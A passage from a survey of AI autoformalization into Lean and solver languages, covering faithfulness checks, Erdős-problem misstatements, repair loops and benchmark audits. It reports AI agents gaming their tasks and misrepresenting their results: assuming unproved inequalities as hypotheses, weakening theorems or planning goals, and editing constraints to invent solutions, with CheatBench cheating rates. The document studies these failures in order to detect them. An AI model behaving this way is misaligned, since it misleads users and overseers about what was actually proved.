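In later work on 2026 models, *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to translate proofs about numerical methods into Lean. Without explicit rules, Claude assumed inequalities it should have proved, writing them into the theorem as hypotheses. The researchers then told the agents that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". After that, Claude proved 8 of 11 results about one family of algorithms and openly left the other three unproved. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, had the same instruction but at first replaced a multivariable theorem with its one-variable version. After a reminder, it left the original theorem open. These case studies don't give rates, but they show current agents making the kind of change that Kim and colleagues were looking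 for.

Instructions also failed in *LeanSide* (2026), a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step. Human experts judged the formalization unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often a student's mistake stopped the Lean statement from compiling, and the system's repair loop corrected the mistake, although the prompt said to preserve it. The loop made these changes to get the statement to compile, before any proof was attempted. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating by AI agents on tasks unrelated to formalization, also found that explicit instructions reduce cheating but don't reliably prevent it. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, so results from two models may be a poor guide to how a third behaves.

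Lin and colleagues extend the double-proof test to problems with numerical answers. If a problem has one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be wrong. In one example, children share 12 candies and get 4 each, and the problem is to find the number of children. The formalization required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable. The test flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's statements for 1.8% of problems, and 5.4% of the statements from three open-weight translators. Both figures are minimums, because the test catches a wrong statement only if the prover finds both proofs. They measure loose translation rather than gaming, because the translators didn't write the proofs.

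To find the second proof, Lin and colleagues gave their own provers a larger reward for proving two different answers, so that a prover exploiting a loose statement also helps detect it. They left the original provers out of this test partly because those provers often rewrote the statement they were given. Lin and colleagues don't say whether the rewriting made the proofs easier, and the original provers had not been trained in the required format.

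A system can prevent such rewriting automatically. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes agents that prove programs correct under a lock. The theorem must match the pipeline's version byte for byte, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. Instead of proving a theorem, an agent can report it as false and give reasons, an option GPT-5 lacked in the second stage. Requiring a match with the first-stage file would have blocked all 107 of GPT-5's additions, but not DeepSeek-R1's version of the medals premise, which was already in the file when the lock was applied.

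## Does a checked proof show that the intended theorem was proved?

Even with such a lock, when an AI system claims to have solved an open problem, somebody has to decide whether a few lines of Lean express the problem that mathematicians wanted solved.

### What the kernel compares

Lean's kernel checks the proof, which can save people a great deal of reading. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and that a later formalization took 1.2 million lines of Lean. The kernel can check those lines, but a person has to read the statement they prove and the definitions it uses.

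A wrong definition can leave a statement looking right. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, describe a Google DeepMind library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. One definition in the library was for polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + x + 1. It originally read:

`∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`

In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, and the coefficients above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfies a definition that requires every coefficient to be odd. Any theorem that begins "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would be true because there are no such polynomials, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

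Stricter checking of the proof doesn't help with this kind of mistake. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, to compare an untrusted proof with a trusted copy of the statement. Like the lock on the VeriContest agents, Comparator requires an identical statement and allows only the standard axioms. It also rechecks the proof in the kernel from scratch and requires every definition behind the statement to be unchanged, so a prover can't get past it by redefining "prime", for example. But if the trusted copy contains the faulty definition of odd coefficients, Comparator will hold every prover to it.

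### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. On 30 November 2025, in the Lean community chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) passed on the news that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved problem 124 in Lean "all by itself".

About forty minutes later, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has argued for years that his colleagues should use proof assistants, asked for two checks "before everyone goes crazy". He said somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct, and somebody should make sure the literature didn't already contain a solution, but he didn't ask anyone to check the proof.

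The statement came from the Formal Conjectures library. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on it, defended it in a comment on Bloom's site. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) quotes him as calling it "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture."

The problem is about sums of powers. Take different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, such that:

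1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Each number has a list of powers, which is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on for 3, 1, 4, 16 and so on for 4, and 1, 7, 49 and so on for 7. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with each entry used at most once.

When the lists start with 1, as they do here, the answer is yes and the proof is short. Put all the entries in increasing order. A known result called Brown's criterion guarantees that every positive whole number is such a sum if the first entry is 1 and no entry is larger than 1 plus the sum of the entries before it. Let M be the next entry, and consider the powers of one of the numbers, d, that came before M. They add up to 1 + d + … + dᵏ⁻¹ = (dᵏ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵏ is the first power of d not yet used. Since dᵏ is at least M, this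 is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Adding up the contributions of all the numbers gives:

sum so far ≥ (M − 1) × (1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1)) ≥ M − 1

So M is at most 1 plus the sum so far, as the criterion requires.

The hard version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. In this version, the answer must stay "yes" even after the first few powers are removed from every list. Removing only the 1s breaks the short proof, because the smallest entry is then 3. This version also requires the numbers to have no common factor. If they were all even, every sum without the 1s would be even, so no odd number could be reached.

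The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and that the version without it follows from Brown's criterion. Nobody noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle, which found and formalized a proof within hours. Leaving out a hypothesis usually makes a theorem harder to prove, but here it made the problem easier because it also let the sums use the 1s.

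Bloom confirmed in the thread that Aristotle had proved a problem Erdős had posed in two obscure 1997 problem collections, but said the proof appeared not to address the harder version. He speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswrote it. But he also found it strange that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that all four mathematicians had overlooked it. Alexeev agreed that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version.

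Firsching and colleagues report that the formal statement also included an extra hypothesis by mistake. A proof that relied on it would have established a weaker result than the one posed on the website, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the same argument also proves the statement without it.

Apart from that slip, the Lean statement matched the website, and the website matched what Erdős printed in 1997. It is unclear whether the 1997 text matched what Erdős meant. Bloom proposed adding the missing condition to the main statement and keeping the problem open. The unchanged Lean file would then no longer match the main problem on the page.

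### Faithful to the text or to the intention

A formal statement can therefore be faithful to a printed text and still miss the intended problem. Anyone who reads both languages can compare a Lean statement with a sentence, but comparing it with the intended problem requires evidence about what the writer wanted to know. Bloom's website already contains judgments about what Erdős meant. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously or unclearly, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each.

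Sometimes another paper supplies the evidence. Problem 918 is about colouring the vertices of an infinite graph so that vertices joined by an edge always get different colours. It asks whether a certain very large graph can exist in which every subgraph of a certain smaller infinite size has chromatic number ℵ₀, meaning that it needs as many colours as there are whole numbers. In a 1968 paper the condition is "at most ℵ₀", but in a 1969 paper it is exactly ℵ₀. The website and a draft formalization followed the later wording, which makes the problem trivial. If we take a subgraph of the required size and delete all its edges, one colour is enough, so no graph meets the condition. (The draft didn't allow anyone to delete edges, but DeepMind's prover AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version as well.)

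An easy solution suggests that a problem's text is wrong, but doesn't prove it, because Erdős did sometimes miss easy solutions. The original wording of problem 728 allowed unwanted trivial solutions, so the website's users had to reconstruct what he meant. Tao described an AI solution of January 2026 as solving it "in the spirit of the problem", as those users had reconstructed it. This standard is reasonable, but no proof checker can apply it.

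In problem 741, the answer depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is, roughly, the share of whole numbers that belong to it. Among the first N numbers, this share may settle as N grows or keep moving up and down, and exact density exists only if it settles. Upper density is the highest level that the share keeps coming back to, and lower density is the lowest. An AI agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved that part for upper density. The lower-density reading is still open.

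The same agent resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems in total. Firsching and colleagues describe these as nine Erdős problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count seven, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. The two papers agree about what the kernel accepted but differ over how much of each original problem it settled.

### Two disproofs of the unit-distance conjecture

A statement can also be entirely faithful and still be easy to confuse with a stronger theorem that goes by the same name. The conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026 is about ν(n), the largest possible number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. In 1946, Erdős conjectured that ν(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean project from June 2026, proves the literal negation, following a one-page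 argument by Levent Alpöge:

- For every C > 0 and every N, there is a set of n ≥ N points with more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1.

A problem on a public list of Lean challenges asks for a stronger result, which OpenAI's construction provides:

- There is a fixed δ > 0 such that ν(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ) for arbitrarily large n.

The second statement implies the first, because C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows and so eventually falls below δ, whatever C is. The converse is false. If ν(n) were about n^(1 + 1/√L), where L = log log n, it would break Erdős's bound for every C, because 1/√L is larger than C/L once L is larger than C². But there would be no fixed gain δ, because 1/√L also shrinks towards 0.

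Both theorems refute what Erdős conjectured in 1946, but the literal negation is the weaker of the two. Only the stronger one also refutes a looser conjecture, that the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. According to its description, the June project proves the weaker theorem, and Alpöge gave up the fixed gain so that he could use more elementary tools. Someone who hears only that Lean has confirmed that the unit-distance conjecture is false can't tell which theorem it confirmed. An independent check of the project makes this easier to find out, because it states the theorem in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions and uses Comparator to test the proof against that file.

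### Errors in formal mathematics benchmarks

Most known misstatements are more ordinary than these. Harmonic's news page claimed that Aristotle had solved several open Erdős problems, but John Baez pointed out that its proof for problem 480 was trivial and exploited an error in the formalization. For problem 367, Alexeev wrote the final formal statement by hand to guard against such exploits, according to Tao, who is quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

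Firsching and colleagues count 291 misstatements that contributors to the Formal Conjectures library have fixed. They sort them by where the error came from:

| Source of the error | What went wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean parsed the text differently from what the writer expected | 9 |
| Translation | The writer missed a feature of Lean's types or operators | 103 |
| Translation | The writer misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a hypothesis | 140 |
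| Incomplete text | The text relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
| Faulty text | The problem changed as people repeated it, usually through typos | 15 |
| Faulty text | The text contained a mathematical error | 1 |

The first row includes a misplaced bracket in problem 1054. The problem is whether the quotients f(n)/n get arbitrarily large, but the bracket made "= ∞" apply to each quotient separately, and each quotient is finite. The second row includes the odd coefficients and errors about natural numbers. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and subtraction on them never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 = 0.

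Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. In the other 39, a translator could follow the text exactly and still get the wrong problem, because the text itself contains an error. The true share of such cases is probably higher than 13%, since these errors are harder to spot. A Lean expert can often find a translation error by comparing the formula with the text, but only someone who knows the subject or looks up the older papers will notice an error in the text.

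The 291 cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many misstatements remain. An audit of 100 statements from the library comes closer. It found 14 unfaithful ones, which Firsching and colleagues treat as a minimum:

- 7 had small changes of meaning that left a valid problem at least as hard as the original;
- 4 were impossible to prove as written;
- 3 were weaker than the intended claim.

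Only the last three could give a prover credit for a theorem it hadn't proved. The researchers therefore conclude, fairly, that the errors hardly affect their benchmark scores. But the audit may be a poor guide to open problems. Half of the 100 statements were textbook results, basic facts about definitions or simple tests, and the other half were research problems that mathematicians had already solved. The library has Lean proofs for 98% of its tests, and a successful proof is some evidence that a simple statement is right. An open problem has no proof to check the statement against.

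### Statements fixed before the proof

On 1 September 2026, the research organization Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 open conjectures for models to prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom selected the problems. Where Erdős's text contained several candidate questions, he chose the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, usually the hardest. Somebody who knew the literature had therefore chosen the intended version of these problems before any model tried to solve them, which hadn't happened with problem 124.

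Fifty of the formal statements came from the Formal Conjectures library, where human reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem.

Epoch AI reports no errors in the 68 statements, but warns that "errors may exist". Its staff aren't Lean experts, and at launch they were still looking for more expert reviewers. This caution seems right. If the audit's rate of 14% applied to the 50 statements from the library, about seven would be unfaithful and one or two would be too weak, although Bloom's selection may well be better than the audited sample. The 18 new statements are fairly simple, which makes errors less likely. But the table above suggests that a reviewer needs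 expertise in both Lean and number theory, to know, for example, that subtraction in Lean stops at 0 and which conditions number theorists leave unsaid.

The evidence is better for the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra has resolved, because Bloom has studied the proofs and written informal accounts of them. Astra resolved two in the benchmark run and three in further attempts. Problem 126 concerns the number of primes that divide at least one of the pairwise sums of n different whole numbers. Erdős wanted a proof that this number grows faster than log n. Astra's strongest proof shows that it is at least a constant times √n, a much stronger result. A misstatement like the one about odd coefficients would be unlikely to lead to such a theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom still call these accounts placeholders until human experts have written full papers.

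The paper gives two slightly different versions of another solved problem, the Erdős–Sós conjecture. The conjecture gives a number of edges that forces a graph to contain every tree of a given size, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. In the paper's list of problems, a graph with 7 vertices needs at least 11.5 edges, and so 12, to guarantee that it contains every tree with 5 vertices. In the paper's account of the solution, it needs more than 10.5, and so 11. A Lean statement has to use one of these bounds. Either is safe here, because the proof as Bloom sketches it works for 11 edges and therefore also for 12.

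Independent statements have also helped confirm larger claims. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two well-known open questions, the Formal Conjectures library already contained formal statements of both. Others then proved those statements in Lean. This rules out one source of error, since nobody could have adjusted the statements to suit the proofs.

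OpenAI did much the same when it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion and are the subject of a million-dollar prize. Firsching and colleagues report that OpenAI's Lean theorem is their library's statement, with changes only to imports, labels and notation. It covers two of the four alternatives in the official description of the prize problem, those in which a smooth flow can break down under a suitable smooth external force. In the other two, there is no external force and smooth solutions always exist. OpenAI's theorem therefore matches the official text, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force, because the two pairs of alternatives don't contradict each other.

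## Which mistranslations does the solver or compiler catch?

Expert review like Bloom's is too slow for a system that answers everyday questions, but running a formalization provides some checks automatically. The parser reports bad grammar, and the compiler of a typed language such as Lean also rejects a predicate applied to the wrong kind of thing. The program may crash or run out of time. The solver can test whether the premises contradict each other, or whether it can prove both a claim and its negation. If the question is multiple-choice, the system can also count the options that the solver accepts, and any number other than one means that something has gone wrong.

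### The insurance example under each check

In the insurance example, Ana is a member who pays and Bo is a member who doesn't. To apply the last check, we can turn the example into an exam question that asks which one of these must be true:

- A: Ana is insured.
- B: Ana is not insured.
- C: Bo is insured.
- D: Bo is not insured.

The correct axioms prove only A. The four faulty versions give these results:

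| Faulty version | Runs without error? | Premises consistent? | Options proved | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication reversed | yes | yes | D | no |
| Payment condition dropped | yes | yes | A and C | yes, by counting options |
| Insured(ana) added | yes | yes | A | no |
| ¬Pays(ana) added | yes | no | all four | yes, by either check |

The table has no column for proving both a claim and its negation, because for a single set of axioms this is the same as testing for consistency.

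Counting the provable options catches the dropped condition only because one option mentions Bo's insurance. If C were "Ana does not pay", the rule without the payment condition would prove only A and pass. The reversed rule passes here with the wrong answer, D, but if the exam didn't offer D, the rule would prove no option and the check would catch it. The check is sure to catch only the contradiction, whatever the options are.

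Detecting contradictory premises requires a separate test of the premises alone, because Z3 returns the same "unsat" for contradictory premises as for a valid proof. With first-order axioms, the prover may run out of time before it finds the contradiction. A contradiction may also come from the source text, as in the FOLIO story about James, and in that case the formalization is faithful.

Type checking catches a little more than a grammar check does. If a model writes a rule about Pays(x) and a fact HasPaid(ana), Lean rejects HasPaid unless the model has declared it. If the model declares both predicates, Lean reports no error, even though the rule and the fact remain unconnected.

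Type-checking a theorem statement is a weak test because the proof can be missing. In *Sage*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a translator that leaves out the condition that an object must be the smallest of its kind. The statement then claims only that some such object exists, and Lean accepts it with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. Similarly, if the model writes a guess into the statement of a "find x" problem, the statement type-checks whether or not the guess is right. Hirtz and colleagues found that a baseline that wrote each statement in one step, without seeing a solution, inserted an answer in 70.9% of cases, according to a model that audited the output. Their system, which works in four stages and gives the model feedback on meaning as well as compiler errors, reduced this to 2.7%.

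### Repair from error messages

When a formalization fails to run, most systems prompt the model to try again. Logic-LM's self-refiner sends the model the solver's error message and examples of common errors with their fixes. It repeats this until the solver reports no errors or the model has used up its attempts.

This stopping rule accepts the first version that runs. Suppose the model writes the insurance rule with Pays(x, premium) but has declared Pays with one argument, as in the fact Pays(ana). Z3 reports an error. The right repair is to change Pays(x, premium) to Pays(x). Deleting it also removes the error and ends the loop, but leaves the rule without its payment condition. Hirtz and colleagues say that compiler feedback alone often leads the model to drop a hypothesis or make it trivial. The LeanSide repair loop similarly made translations less faithful by correcting students' mistakes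 so that their steps would compile.

Pan and colleagues report how many formalizations ran before and after repair, and how many of those gave the right answer. Since repair changes only formalizations that failed to run, the accuracy of the repaired ones can be worked out from these figures:

| Model and task | Ran, before → after repair | Right among those that ran at first | Right among those repaired (derived) |
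|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, FOLIO | 79.9% → 85.8% | 80.4% | about 73% |
| GPT-4, AR-LSAT | 32.6% → 39.8% | 60.0% | about 53% |
| GPT-3.5, FOLIO | 66.7% → 84.3% | 61.8% | about 74% |
| GPT-3.5, AR-LSAT | 11.3% → 21.8% | 57.7% | about 63% |

GPT-4's repaired formalizations were right less often than those that ran at first, but GPT-3.5's were right more often. GPT-4 had only about 12 repaired formalizations for FOLIO and 17 for AR-LSAT, too few to show that repaired formalizations are especially bad. However, repair can hide mistranslations. About 8 of the 17 on AR-LSAT ran and gave a wrong answer. Before repair, their failure to run was a signal to fall back on chain-of-thought, but repair removed that signal.

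In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o make up to three rounds of repairs on AR-LSAT's 230 problems. With two rounds, 224 programs ran and 105 answers were right. With three, 225 programs ran but only 84 answers were right. They suggest that extra repairs can make a program run without making it correct. But the third round can't have caused the whole drop, because only six programs were still failing after two. Most of the drop must come from chance, because the model samples a new plan for each problem every time the experiment runs.

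Repair is riskier when the solver reports that a problem has no solution, because the model may have added a constraint that the text doesn't contain, or the report may be correct. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) studied this with 77 problems about tasks such as seating, timetabling and work rosters, 14 of which had no solution. Two models translated the problems into Answer Set Programming, a logic language whose solver looks for an assignment that satisfies every constraint. When the weaker model received only the solver's message that no solution existed, it fabricated one for 79% of the impossible problems by editing the constraints until the solver found a solution.

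Sarkar's alternative gives the model the constraints that conflict. A program tries removing each constraint in turn and leaves it out if the remaining ones are still contradictory. The result is a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were removed. For the insurance axioms with ¬Pays(ana) added, the core would be Pays(ana) and ¬Pays(ana). The model then has to decide whether it mistranslated one of these constraints or the text itself contains the conflict.

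With this feedback, fabrication fell from 11 of the 14 impossible problems to 1 (7%). Sarkar attributes the whole difference to the core, but the new prompt also told the model that the problem might have no solution and that it could leave the translation unchanged. That permission alone may have prevented some fabrications. The stronger model fabricated nothing with either kind of feedback.

Neither kind of feedback helps when the model leaves a constraint out. The program then runs and returns a solution that may break the missing rule, and the repair loop never starts.

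### Solvable plans and faithful plans

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (August 2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues measured how many formalizations pass the solver without being faithful. A model translates planning tasks from English into PDDL, the language that Faithful Chain-of-Thought used for robot tasks, and a planner tries to solve them. Because the model writes the goal, it can make the task easier. If the instruction is to put the red block on the blue one and the blue block on the green one, the model can write a goal that mentions only where the red block goes, and the planner can still find a plan.

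The researchers define the gap as the share of all tasks whose specification the planner can solve, minus the share whose specification is both solvable and faithful. To judge faithfulness, a program compares each solvable specification with a reference version of the task. It checks three things:

- The goal must be equivalent to the reference goal, after the program has matched up the names.
- The objects and their types must be the same.
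- The actions must have matching preconditions and effects, and the plan must work when the program replays it under the reference rules.

The researchers used this checker only to evaluate the systems, not to train them. A system couldn't use the checker on a new task, because there would be no reference to compare against. The checker may also reject some harmless differences in how a model writes an action, which would make the systems look less faithful than they are.

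The results below are averages over four kinds of task, with at most six calls to the planner per task. The last column gives the share of solvable specifications that were unfaithful.

| System | Solvable | Solvable and faithful | Gap (points) | Unfaithful among solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain-of-thought | 15.5% | 11.6% | 3.9 | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation without repair | 34.8% | 27.1% | 7.7 | 22.1% |
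| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted repair | 49.8% | 37.5% | 12.3 | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted repair | 54.3% | 43.0% | 11.3 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 4.5 | 6.4% |

In prompted repair, the model revises its specification after reading the planner's error report. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of solvable specifications by 15.0 points but the share of faithful ones by only 10.4, so about a third of the gain in solvable specifications came from unfaithful ones.

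The gap can be misleading without the last column. It equals the share of specifications that are solvable multiplied by the share of solvable specifications that are unfaithful, so a system that produces few solvable specifications has a small gap regardless of how faithful they are. Chain-of-thought has a smaller gap than the trained method, although a quarter of its solvable specifications were unfaithful.

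The trained method uses one model as an Actor that writes the specification, a Judge that predicts whether the planner will solve it, and an Editor that repairs it if the planner fails. The Actor's reward combines the planner's result with the Judge's score. Zhang and colleagues also trained a simpler version only on the planner's success, and it did much worse. It produced solvable specifications for 39.8% of tasks but faithful ones for only 25.6%, so more than a third of the solvable ones were unfaithful, and weakened goals were the most common fault.

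Why adding a Judge helps is unclear, because the Judge also learns only from the planner's results. A perfect predictor of those results would give a solvable specification the highest score whether or not it was faithful. In practice, the Judge's scores averaged 0.76 for faithful specifications and 0.48 for solvable but unfaithful ones. Perhaps unfaithful specifications resemble the ones that fail, so the Judge gives them lower scores. If so, the benefit depends on the Judge being imperfect, and better training on the same results could reduce that benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the Judge's scores track correctness, but only by assuming that the planner's success nearly always matches correctness.

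### Questions with exactly one right option

The number of solutions can be a reason to distrust a formalization even if it runs. In *SatLM* (2023), a model writes the problem as a set of constraints, and the solver reports an error if they have no solution or allow several answers. The system uses these errors to decide when not to answer. On GSM-SYS, a set of maths problems that need systems of equations, 77% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 45% for a baseline that wrote ordinary programs.

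In the problem about Rob and Royce, if the model omits the fact that Rob took 120 minutes, the equation for Royce's time has many solutions and the system can abstain. If the model instead doubles the wrong quantity, the equations still have one solution, 320, and the system returns it without detecting the error.

Draft-and-Prune makes another attempt instead of abstaining. For each question, the model writes up to twenty plans in English, each describing the variables and how to express the constraints, and then turns each plan into a program. Programs that don't run get up to two rounds of repair. The solver then tests every answer option against each program. If Sᵢ is the set of options that program i accepts, the pruning rule is:

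- keep program i only if |Sᵢ| = 1.

Ni and colleagues discard a program as contradictory if it accepts no answer option and as ambiguous if it accepts several, then choose the answer by a vote among the remaining programs. These labels can be wrong when the question asks what must be true, because contradictory premises then make every option acceptable, while premises that are too weak may leave none.

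On AR-LSAT, GPT-4 with twenty attempts per question scored 45.1% without pruning and 78.4% with it. To see where the improvement came from, Ni and colleagues report two rates. The execution rate is the share of questions with at least one usable program, and the other is the accuracy on those questions. Overall accuracy is the product of the two. With pruning, a program counts as usable only if it leaves exactly one option:

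| GPT-4 on AR-LSAT | Execution rate | Accuracy when a program was usable | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, no fallback | 32.6% | 60.0% | 19.6% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 1 attempt | 43.3% | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 20 attempts | 91.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% |

Pruning makes the remaining answers more reliable, and extra attempts leave more questions with an answer. With one attempt, pruning lowers overall accuracy from 41.8% to 36.4% because some discarded programs would have given the right answer.

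The results for GPT-4o show how many mistranslations the rule catches. In a single attempt, about 97% of its programs ran, but only 44.6% of the questions had a program that left exactly one option. More than half of the programs that ran were therefore faulty in a way that an error message would never have revealed. (The two rates come from separate runs, so the comparison is approximate.)

Some faulty programs still leave exactly one option. For 16 of the 230 questions, every GPT-4 program that survived pruning gave a wrong answer, and for another 16 the wrong programs outvoted at least one with the right answer. A few of the answers counted as wrong may be right, because Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels and one mismatched question in the test. A faulty program that picks the right option, like the insurance axioms with Insured(ana) added, is scored as correct, so the score can't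 be used to detect it.

Draft-and-Prune uses many tokens, and newer models gain less from it. With twenty attempts per question, GPT-4o used about 125,000 tokens, roughly three times as many as for twenty chains-of-thought. With ten attempts, the method raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 83.0% with chain-of-thought to 93.8%, but Kimi-K2.5 scored about 95.5% with either method.

Pruning works on AR-LSAT because the exam's writers gave each question exactly one right option, so the system can reject any formalization that makes no option or several options right. This check can't reject a consistent formalization when the possible answers are "true", "false" and "uncertain". Any consistent set of axioms proves the claim, proves its negation or proves neither, so exactly one of the three answers always applies. On ProofWriter, which uses these answers, pruning left GPT-4's accuracy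 unchanged at 98.3%.

An open question offers even less to check against. If someone asks which members are insured, nobody knows in advance how many names the answer should contain, so a formalization that returns only Ana would pass, and so would one that returns Ana and Bo.

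## Can a second translation expose an error in the first?

A test for contradictions works on one formalization at a time and misses most errors. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, planted a fault in each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. One faulty version reversed what the machine must do when the dialysis fluid drops below 33°C. They put the faulty requirements into the full set one at a time, and all 64 resulting sets were still consistent. But when Z3 compared each faulty requirement's formula with the original's, it distinguished 63 of the 64 pairs.

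That comparison needs a formula for the correct requirement, which a system translating a new text doesn't have. A solver can't compare a formula with an English sentence, but the system can translate the sentence again and have a solver compare the two formulas.

### How a solver compares two formulas

Singh and colleagues tested equivalence with two queries to Z3, one for each direction. A single query does the same job:

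- φ and ψ are equivalent if ¬(φ ↔ ψ) is unsatisfiable.

The formula ¬(φ ↔ ψ) means "φ and ψ differ", so "unsat" means that the two translations agree. Suppose one translation of the insurance rule is complete and another drops the payment condition:

- φ: ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Pays(x) → Insured(x))
- ψ: ∀x (Member(x) → Insured(x))

Here the solver returns "sat" and can produce a situation on which the two formulas disagree, in which a member doesn't pay and isn't insured. Someone can check, without reading either formula, whether the text allows that situation.

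Both translations have to use the same predicates, because a solver treats Pays and HasPaid as unrelated. Some researchers match predicates by similar spelling, but Brunello and colleagues point out in their survey that this fails when two words name the same property or one word names two. It is safer to give the model a fixed list of predicates, as Hall and Eiers did with 85 variables for the dialysis machine. Such a list can still hide errors, because two different requirements may look the same if the list lacks the words to separate them, as happened with the one undetected fault.

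Testing whether two theorem statements in Lean are equivalent means proving each from the other, which can be hard. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for several proof assistants, uses a weaker test. A model formalizes a theorem, describes the result in English, and formalizes that description. The benchmark records whether the proof assistant accepts each of the two formalizations. The proof assistants Rocq and HOL Light accepted about a third of the formalizations at each step, and Lean accepted about 11%. *ITPEval* calls this a coarse signal because two accepted statements can mean different things.

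### Translating the same text more than once

The simplest design translates the text several times in separate calls. Hall and Eiers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output vary, and Z3 compared every pair. For 12 of the 64 requirements, at least two translations were not equivalent. (The paper also reports that only 44.0% of all pairs agreed. That can't be right if all five translations agreed for the other 52 requirements, which alone would put the figure above 80%.)

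Some of these disagreements came from the text. For example, one requirement sets a limit for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the next for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed at exactly 200. The system has the model rewrite each flagged requirement until all five translations agree, which worked for all 12. The translations can agree on a reading the engineers didn't want, so the system gives the new wording to a user for review.

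The 52 requirements that passed could still be mistranslated, because one model can make the same mistake five times. Brunello and colleagues note that models from different families tend to make different errors, so comparing translations from several models should be a stronger test.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt instead of the model. The system checks another model's written reasoning by translating each step twice into Prolog, a logic programming language. With one prompt, the translating model translates the step directly. With the other, it first restates the step more strictly, to bring out hidden assumptions, and then translates the restatement. If the two programs differ a lot, the system attributes the failure to translation and not to the reasoning. It compares the programs by how much their facts and constraints overlap, which is less exact than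 testing whether they are equivalent.

Over several rounds of feedback, the share of translations that passed this audit rose from 53.4% to 81.4%, and translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost none. However, the paper describes these errors as syntax failures in the Prolog code, which an ordinary parser could have caught. The drop is therefore not evidence that a second translation finds errors of meaning.

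On 240 reasoning traces that people had checked, SymDiag scored an F1 of 70.7 out of 100 for separating sound reasoning from flawed, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. This was better than checking answers or asking a model for a verdict, and the score fell when Cui and colleagues removed the audit. But the score measures how well the whole system finds bad reasoning, and they don't report how many mistranslations the audit catches. The system also accepts a chain of reasoning if every step passes in at least one approved translation, so a single mistranslation that makes a bad step provable could be enough for it to accept a flawed chain.

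### The round trip through Texas law

The third design is the round-trip check, which translates a formalization back into English and then into formal text again. *∀uto∃val* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) used a version of it to test language models. A program generated a random formula, and a model described it in English. The researchers then cleared the model's context so that it could no longer see the formula, and the model translated the description back. A prover tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. The generated formula served as the reference, so a mismatch meant the model had made an error in describing the formula or translating the description back.

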